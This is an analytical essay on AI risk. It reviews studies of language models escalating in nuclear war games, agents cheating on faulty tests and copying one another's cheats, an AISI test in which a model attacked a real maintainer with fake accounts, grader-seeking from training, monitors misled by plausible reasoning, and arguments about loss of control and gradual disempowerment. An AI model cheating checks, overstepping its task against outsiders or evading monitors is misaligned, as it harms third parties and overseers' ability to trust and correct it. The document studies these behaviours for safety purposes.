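*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models are therefore more likely to advise leaders than to launch weapons, and several researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises.

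Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players privately chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

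Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only once by choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne still describes the model as willing to go that far. The objection is fair, but accidents also happen in real crises, which is part of why choosing an action just short of all-out war is dangerous.

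In other simulations, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute avoided war when they set their own aims. They also avoided war after the researchers gave one side extra tactical weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This comes close to testing the first condition by itself, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne supplied a menu, and they don't know which difference explains why players avoided war in the first two versions.

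Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 written scenarios in many versions, and asked for a recommendation five times on each. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them much more often. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. The study didn't test human experts, who might also disagree.

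The language a model reasons in can also change its answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the other side can't retaliate. Five of them launched in most runs, whatever the language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The prompt stressed winning and never mentioned civilians, so these rates don't predict what a model would advise in a real crisis.

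In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began, "You are tested for alignment with human values." The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without this sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success, not because they gave more to civilian deaths. A defence ministry that told a model it was being tested could therefore get a reassuring result that didn't hold in use.

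These simulations are all artificial, and most of the models tested are no longer the newest. But they all show that a model's advice on war can change with details that shouldn't affect it. A leader who asks once, in one language, gets one well-argued answer and can't tell how easily it could have been different.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

An organisation might have several AI agents work together to catch errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make the result less safe. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test included 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so even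 a perfect program would have to treat 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to give up one of the goals.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a program built by a team of nine agents caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than one built by a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the model's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models in the study. Testing a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do, and neither does testing a team on a different task.

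In the sepsis team, one agent managed the project and assigned each of the other eight a part of the program to write. Teams tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they discovered. On the sepsis task, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Agents mostly kept to their own assignments, as people usually want them to, but no one was assigned to check the whole program.

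Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. This brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

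### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Among agents that could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

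Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. They may have learned a working method from the record, even though it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Early warnings from honest agents helped most. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

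Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates could be very different in ordinary work. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company would therefore have to test its own agents together, on its own work.

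## What would make AI a threat to humanity

Harm to humanity as a whole would have to be much larger and harder to reverse than the harm from a faulty benefits program, which can ruin thousands of families but leaves a country that survives and can try to put things right. Researchers mostly discuss three ways AI could cause harm on that scale. In misuse, people use AI to attack others. In loss of control, AI systems act against people's interests until nobody can correct or stop them. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over their own institutions step by step as machines take over the work that gave them that influence.

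Several conditions have to hold together in each case.

| Misuse | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to do harm on a huge scale | An AI system in effect pursues something that people don't want | AI does most of the work that gives people influence |
| AI gives them an ability they lacked | The system is capable enough to get round the people overseeing it | Competition punishes organisations that keep people in charge |
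| They can get the AI without working safeguards | It has the access it would need, or can gain it | Ownership, votes and laws don't make up for the lost influence |
| Defenders can't stop the attack or contain the damage | Nobody detects and stops it in time | People notice too late to reverse the change |

Removing any one condition in a column blocks that route but may not affect the others. A perfectly obedient AI system could not escape its owner's control, but it would be an ideal tool for an owner who wanted to kill people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if every system did what its designers intended.

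### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the best-known step-by-step argument about how people could lose control of AI. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world good enough to account for what power would let them do.

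Such a system might seek power whatever its goal, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
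| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

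The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Both figures are now out of date, because the first two premises have largely come true. Models have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and companies are paying for agents that carry out long tasks alone. If the first two probabilities become 1 and the other four, including the one for how hard the systems are to control, stay as they were, the product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10%, nearly double the earlier estimate. The first premise only requires some set of powerful skills, so it can hold even if current models don't beat the best people at strategy or persuasion.

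### Why multiplying stages can mislead

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but this is hard to do in practice. Suppose that AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a disaster has three stages. Each stage has a probability of 0.9 if control is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Someone who considers the stages separately will give each a probability of 0.5 and arrive at 12.5%. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Multiplying 0.5s gives too low a figure because it ignores that the first stage, if it happens, is evidence that control is hard, which makes the later stages more likely.

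People are reluctant to assign a probability of 0.99 to any claim about the future, so an outcome looks less likely the more stages they divide it into. Ten stages at 0.9 each give an overall probability of 35%. The product also covers only one of the three routes to disaster.

Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too high. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government in the world, and Carlsmith's fifth probability is supposed to account for their response, but a reader who vividly pictures the disaster may forget that response. Leaving out another condition with even odds of holding would double the estimate. Kahneman's warning that confidence comes from the coherence of a story applies here, because six premises in a row make a very coherent story.

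The final percentage is therefore a poor measurement. The premises are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people with estimates of 1% and 30% may agree about everything except whether governments would react in time, and they can then debate that question.

### What extinction would require

Carlsmith's catastrophe is a permanent loss of power, which people might survive. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that this would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole world, but they could not rule it out.

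They identified four things that an AI system would need:

1. an objective of causing extinction
2. control over physical systems that could do it, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The fourth is easy to overlook. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep pursuing the survivors after the power stations had lost their staff. No current AI system could repair its own data centre, let alone run the mines and chip factories that supply it.

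The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a lower standard. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concludes that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving at relevant ones, such as working independently for long periods. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

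The two reports are compatible, because a system could escape control long before it could survive without people. The international report came out in February 2026, so its statement about current abilities needs checking against what models have done since.

### What current systems can do

Hacking tests provide the clearest recent evidence about AI's dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a much harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took it over in every run they completed, with no human help. OpenAI's earlier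 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. A security team would have had more than five hours to notice the intrusion, though some companies would have missed it.

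The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, so the best-protected systems were still out of reach.

These results matter most immediately for misuse, since criminals already have the motive and only need the ability. The public versions of the models have safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in 2025. If that gap holds, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.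 However, AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

Hacking alone probably wouldn't threaten humanity, because companies can restore computers from backups and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. An engineered disease would be worse, because it spreads by itself and the deaths can't be reversed. Hacking meets the second condition for misuse and may soon meet the third, but the condition that defenders can't contain the damage is much more doubtful.

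### What current systems do unasked

A capable system is much less worrying if it reliably keeps to its task. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

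AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. People could still stop the agents, so this was not loss of control.

The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise, so the attack may have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack. The researchers added signs to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to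 attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. The term comes from human psychology, but the model needn't have felt any wish to continue. Training that rewards finishing difficult tasks might produce the same pattern, although Järviniemi and colleagues say they would need details of the training to find out.

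Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they also stated that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but the researchers suspect this is partly because it more often noted that it might be undergoing an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

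*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a version of Carlsmith's argument in which a separate precondition is that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Current models meet this condition at least some of the time, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

In the July attack, the model was trying to solve the challenge people had given it, and it used the maintainer as a means to that end. The attack doesn't show that power was the model's goal, but it is a clear case of misalignment, a difference between what a system in effect pursues and what its developers or users want. Carlsmith's argument requires no more than a system that uses harmful means to reach a goal.

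### Pleasing the grader

Such behaviour may arise partly because training rewards a high score, and a high score isn't always what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether training makes a model more inclined to pursue the score itself. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained each version on invented documents stating that the grader scoring its work preferred one thing and that its users or developers preferred another.

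The documents had to describe both the grader's preference and the users' preference. If they had described only the grader's preference for compact code, a model that switched to that style might have been pursuing the score, or it might have inferred that users would like compact code too. When the two preferences conflict, the model's choice shows which one influences it more.

Later versions sided with the grader more often. A model like this will behave well as long as the grader notices bad behaviour, but it may cheat where the grader can't detect it. The experiment used only one training run, without the safety training companies normally add, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in models people use. It does give a plausible mechanism by which ordinary training could produce unintended misalignment.

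### Whether safeguards would hold

Developers can allow for some misalignment if they can detect and stop the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this case for the company's own models through eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report describes it as only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

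METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

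Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say the company removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for a companion review about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

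Reassurance based on models' limited ability stops being valid as the models improve. The December hacking results show how quickly limits can disappear, although they concern another company's models and so don't refute METR's July conclusion about Anthropic's. Invalid reasoning like Mythos 5's can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident at the company, in which its automated monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour because the model's written reasoning made it look justified.

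### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system deceiving a monitor. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to miss because institutions have always needed human work.

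In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would go to the AI's owners. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. The companies could also use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to regain their influence through politics.

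This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because each choice leading to it makes sense for the person or company making it. A company that keeps people checking every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. Young people may stop training for work they expect machines to take, which gives employers even more reason to use machines.

People could become richer while this happens. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI raises production to 1,000, and the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. They now earn 100, so they can buy more than before despite their smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If production had risen only to 300, the same 10% share would have given the workers 30, half of what they earned before. In what the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even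 their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

The weakest step in this argument is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Governments that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since they also depend less on their citizens' work. Many of them are undemocratic, which supports the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and it keeps much of the money in a large public fund for its citizens. This suggests that institutions that exist before the wealth arrives can survive it, though Norway still needs its people to work.

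*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer after the results of 2026, but more capable AI won't necessarily replace most workers. The Danish payroll data gave no clear sign that it was doing so.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection against this risk must come after developers release their systems, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Developers can test a model for hacking skill, but testing one model cannot show whether a country's voters will lose their influence in twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

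### Intelligence, access and power

Many people doubt that greater intelligence would make AI a threat, because intelligence is not the same as power. The cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. Power depends on money, weapons, allies and a position that other people respect. Even with a perfect plan, building a new weapon takes factories, materials and months of failed trials. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They advise worrying about how much power people give AI systems, regardless of how intelligent the systems are.

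In an article on Bangor University's website, the neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry similarly concludes that AI could kill large numbers of people, but that this "depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control." An AI system that only gives advice could help someone plan a conservatory, for example, while one with executive control could choose the builders and pay them from the owner's account. Thierry was relaxed about the first kind of AI and became worried at the prospect of the second.

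These arguments are right about a lot. A model that can only print text on a screen can't launch a missile, and AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. RAND's requirement that a system survive without human maintenance also makes it very implausible that current AI could suddenly cause human extinction.

But people don't choose all the access a system ends up with. In July, AISI granted internet access for a hacking challenge, and an agent used it to put pressure on a stranger. In the December test, the models used their skill to find ways into a network that nobody had left open for them. Intelligence can help a system that acts through computers gain power, even if it isn't power itself. An AI system that only gives advice could also be enough for misuse, because human attackers already have hands, money and accomplices.

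Competition also pressures people to give AI systems more access. A firm may first ask a model for advice and later let it make payments because waiting for approval is slow. A person may still formally make the final decision but, like the benefits official with three seconds for each claim, have too little time to consider it.

### Whether slow adoption gives enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly that AI will spread slowly enough for people to manage it. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. Hospitals and power companies are slower still, since regulators and insurers want evidence that a new system is safe.

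They apply this to misalignment as well. A system that pursued its instructions in disastrous ways would probably do so first in an unimportant job, and nobody would then put it in charge of anything dangerous. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best forecasting bots had matched the professionals by the summer of 2026, which weakens the first prediction but does not refute it.

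The July incident partly supports them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test, the staff noticed, and AISI changed its procedures before anyone was harmed. But the model answered direct questions about harm correctly and misbehaved only during a long, difficult task. An employer who tried it first on short, easy jobs might have seen nothing wrong.

Slow adoption also does nothing to protect people from users who adopt AI quickly. A criminal can download a new model the day it comes out, without having to convince a regulator first as a hospital does. The companies that build AI can use it in their own research before anyone else adopts it, which is why METR examines that use separately.

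The objection therefore works best against a sudden takeover through hospitals, power grids and armies, which have many safeguards and take years to change. It is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which could happen at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Extra time would help only if people used it to protect their influence.

### Harm without malice

An AI system can cause any of these harms without being conscious or hating anyone. In misuse, the malice comes from the people using the system, and gradual disempowerment requires no malice at all. For example, the program that helped cause the flash crash of 2010 was following instructions that didn't take price into account.

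People could also lose control of an AI that has no malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. An agent that compares plans by how likely they are to complete its task will tend to rate a plan lower if someone is likely to switch the agent off halfway. Unless its developers have found a way to prevent this, it may favour plans that keep people from interfering, even though it has no fear of death.

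People have wiped out other species without meaning to. The sailors who brought rats and pigs to Mauritius did not plan to exterminate the dodo. RAND's first condition for AI to cause human extinction is nevertheless that it has this objective. Vermeer and colleagues have a good reason for including it, because humans, unlike the dodos, would notice the danger and fight back. AI is therefore less likely to cause human extinction as a side effect than a loss of human power, though people who had lost their power would be less able to fight back.

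Thierry thinks AI's lack of emotion is itself a danger, because a highly intelligent system with no empathy or moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath." He imagines asking such a system to solve the climate crisis and getting a plan to reduce the human population. This is no longer a realistic mistake for a language model, which was trained on plenty of text about why people would object. Current models can identify much of what matters morally but are less reliable at acting on it.

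How dangerous it is for AI to lack discernment depends on which part is missing. A system that is bad at seeing what matters to people will cause plenty of accidents, but it will also be bad at deceiving them, because it won't know which official is lonely or which lie a manager would believe. Its clumsy mistakes also give people an early warning. A system with what Aristotle called cleverness, but without practical wisdom, would be far more dangerous, because it would see what matters to people very well and not be guided by any concern for them.

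Making AI more perceptive could therefore increase the danger if its aims don't improve as well. Mythos 5 was perceptive enough to state, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, but this understanding did not reliably affect what it did next.

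## Whether societies can choose how AI develops

People can guard against the dangers of AI only if they can influence how it develops, and some people in the industry think that nobody can. Mechanize, a company that aims for "the full automation of the economy", published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, takes its message to be that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. The argument runs:

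1. If people can build something and make money from it, somebody will build it.
2. Anyone who refuses falls behind those who don't.
3. So refusing changes who builds the thing, but not whether it exists.

The claim that societies cannot choose how AI develops is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. This view has some support, because inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so people would still have had telephones if Bell had lost interest.

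### What people can still choose

MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the refrigerator as a counterexample. Refrigerators can run on gas, but most homes have electric ones because the power industry influenced what people bought decades ago. The example is modest, since people would probably have refrigerated their food either way.

Societies have had more choice over energy. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of public opposition. Both countries had the technology and could make money from it. German subsidies also helped create the mass market that made solar panels cheap.

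Determinism is therefore most plausible about what people will eventually discover, and much less plausible about when they discover it, which version they use and who controls it. The online essay *human agency at stake* says those who think AI's course is fixed believe that people discover the possible technologies rather than create them, and that people don't control the order or direction of discovery. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. Drago argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, and a dangerous ability does less harm if the defence against it comes first.

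Believing that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right, but his prediction was partly about his own behaviour, since senators vote on whether to pass such a law. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that companies and countries feel pressure to be first when they believe AI will transform society.

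*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic thinking among the industry's critics too, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI is heading for catastrophe unless governments stop it. But such a warning makes sense only if governments can still act on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people who can choose may not know enough to choose well. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

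Collingridge's example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, they had already built suburbs that depended on cars.

Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it changes quickly, works in ways nobody can inspect, and spreads across many industries at once. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, adds that new rules take years to put in place, so they may apply to systems that companies have already replaced.

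Collingridge's dilemma applies differently to different parts of AI. The bad behaviour of AI agents is a fairly favourable case, because developers and government testers documented it in 2026 and companies can still retrain or withdraw a model within months. The effects on people's skills and political influence are much less certain and could take decades to appear, but organisations are already rearranging their work around AI. A council that has dismissed the officials who could check benefit claims will find it hard to go back, even if it later discovers problems.

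Open-weight models leave no middle period at all. Their developer has complete control until it publishes the weights and can't recall them afterwards.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct, since they can't foresee every harm. For AI, this would mean releasing a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone, avoiding dependence on one supplier, and keeping some staff who can do the work without it. These measures all cost money, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't take them.

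### The race as a game

A simple game shows why a developer might rush even if it would rather be careful. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or rush, and a higher score means a better outcome for that developer. If both are careful, each scores 3. If both rush, each scores 2. If only one rushes, it scores 4 and the careful one scores 1.

| One developer's choice | Its result if the other is careful | Its result if the other rushes |
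|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |
| Rush, with a certain penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rush, with a 40% chance of that penalty | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Without a penalty, each developer gets 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Asking either developer to be more responsible won't help much, because it would get only 1 if it agreed and its rival didn't.

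A reliable penalty of 2 makes care the better choice in both columns. But if inspectors catch only 40% of breaches, the average penalty for rushing is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1, so both developers rush again. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be more than 1. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half of all breaches, and if they catch a quarter, the penalty has to be above 4. Detection is a serious difficulty with AI because a company can skip a safety test without anyone outside noticing.

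The game also leaves out the risk that rushing poses to the winner. Suppose a developer who rushes has a probability r of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing. A developer who rushes alone then gets 4 × (1 − r) on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful if r is above 25%. If both rush, each gets 2 × (1 − r) on average, which is more than the 1 a developer gets by being careful while the other rushes, as long as r is below 50%. The same thresholds apply if one developer's disaster also ruins the other, as long as the two risks are independent.

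Between 25% and 50%, each developer does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) models races to build more capable AI as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, good evidence that the other side is being careful can be enough to make a developer careful too, without any penalty.

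A large prize can make rushing worthwhile even at high risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average and gives the winner a prize of 100, plus smaller payments each round. A company that rushes by making unsafe choices may lose everything. Two companies that are always careful get 59 each. If always rushing carries a 30% risk of ruin, two companies that do so average about 48 each, but a company that rushes alone averages about 85. Against a careful rival, a company would do better by also being careful only if the risk exceeded 51%.

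Falling behind drove players in AI race games to develop unsafely. This suggests that a company in second place may be harder to persuade to develop safely than the leader. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models used more extreme strategies than people did in such games, so a company shouldn't rely on a model's advice about whether to rush.

Care may not always slow a developer down. If customers refuse to use agents that exceed their instructions, the careful company could win more business. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival countries and states explicitly that they cut back on safety if safety work slows the growth of AI's abilities. In the model, each country cares about how its AI compares with its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security even though its own AI is as good as before. Two equally matched countries that slow down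 together can both keep their positions.

### Four precedents

Societies have restrained powerful technologies before. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

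This pause was fairly easy to arrange. The field was small, had hardly any products to sell and depended on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could make safety rules a condition of its funding. Some AI specialists are also worried about their own work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites "Pacing the frontier", a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made in July 2026. But private money pays for most AI development, and most employees have little say in what their companies build.

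Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for longer. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so trying this with people would have been very dangerous, and most infertile couples had better options. We can learn little from this precedent about whether people would give up AI, because AI promises plenty of money and military power and cloning babies never promised much of either.

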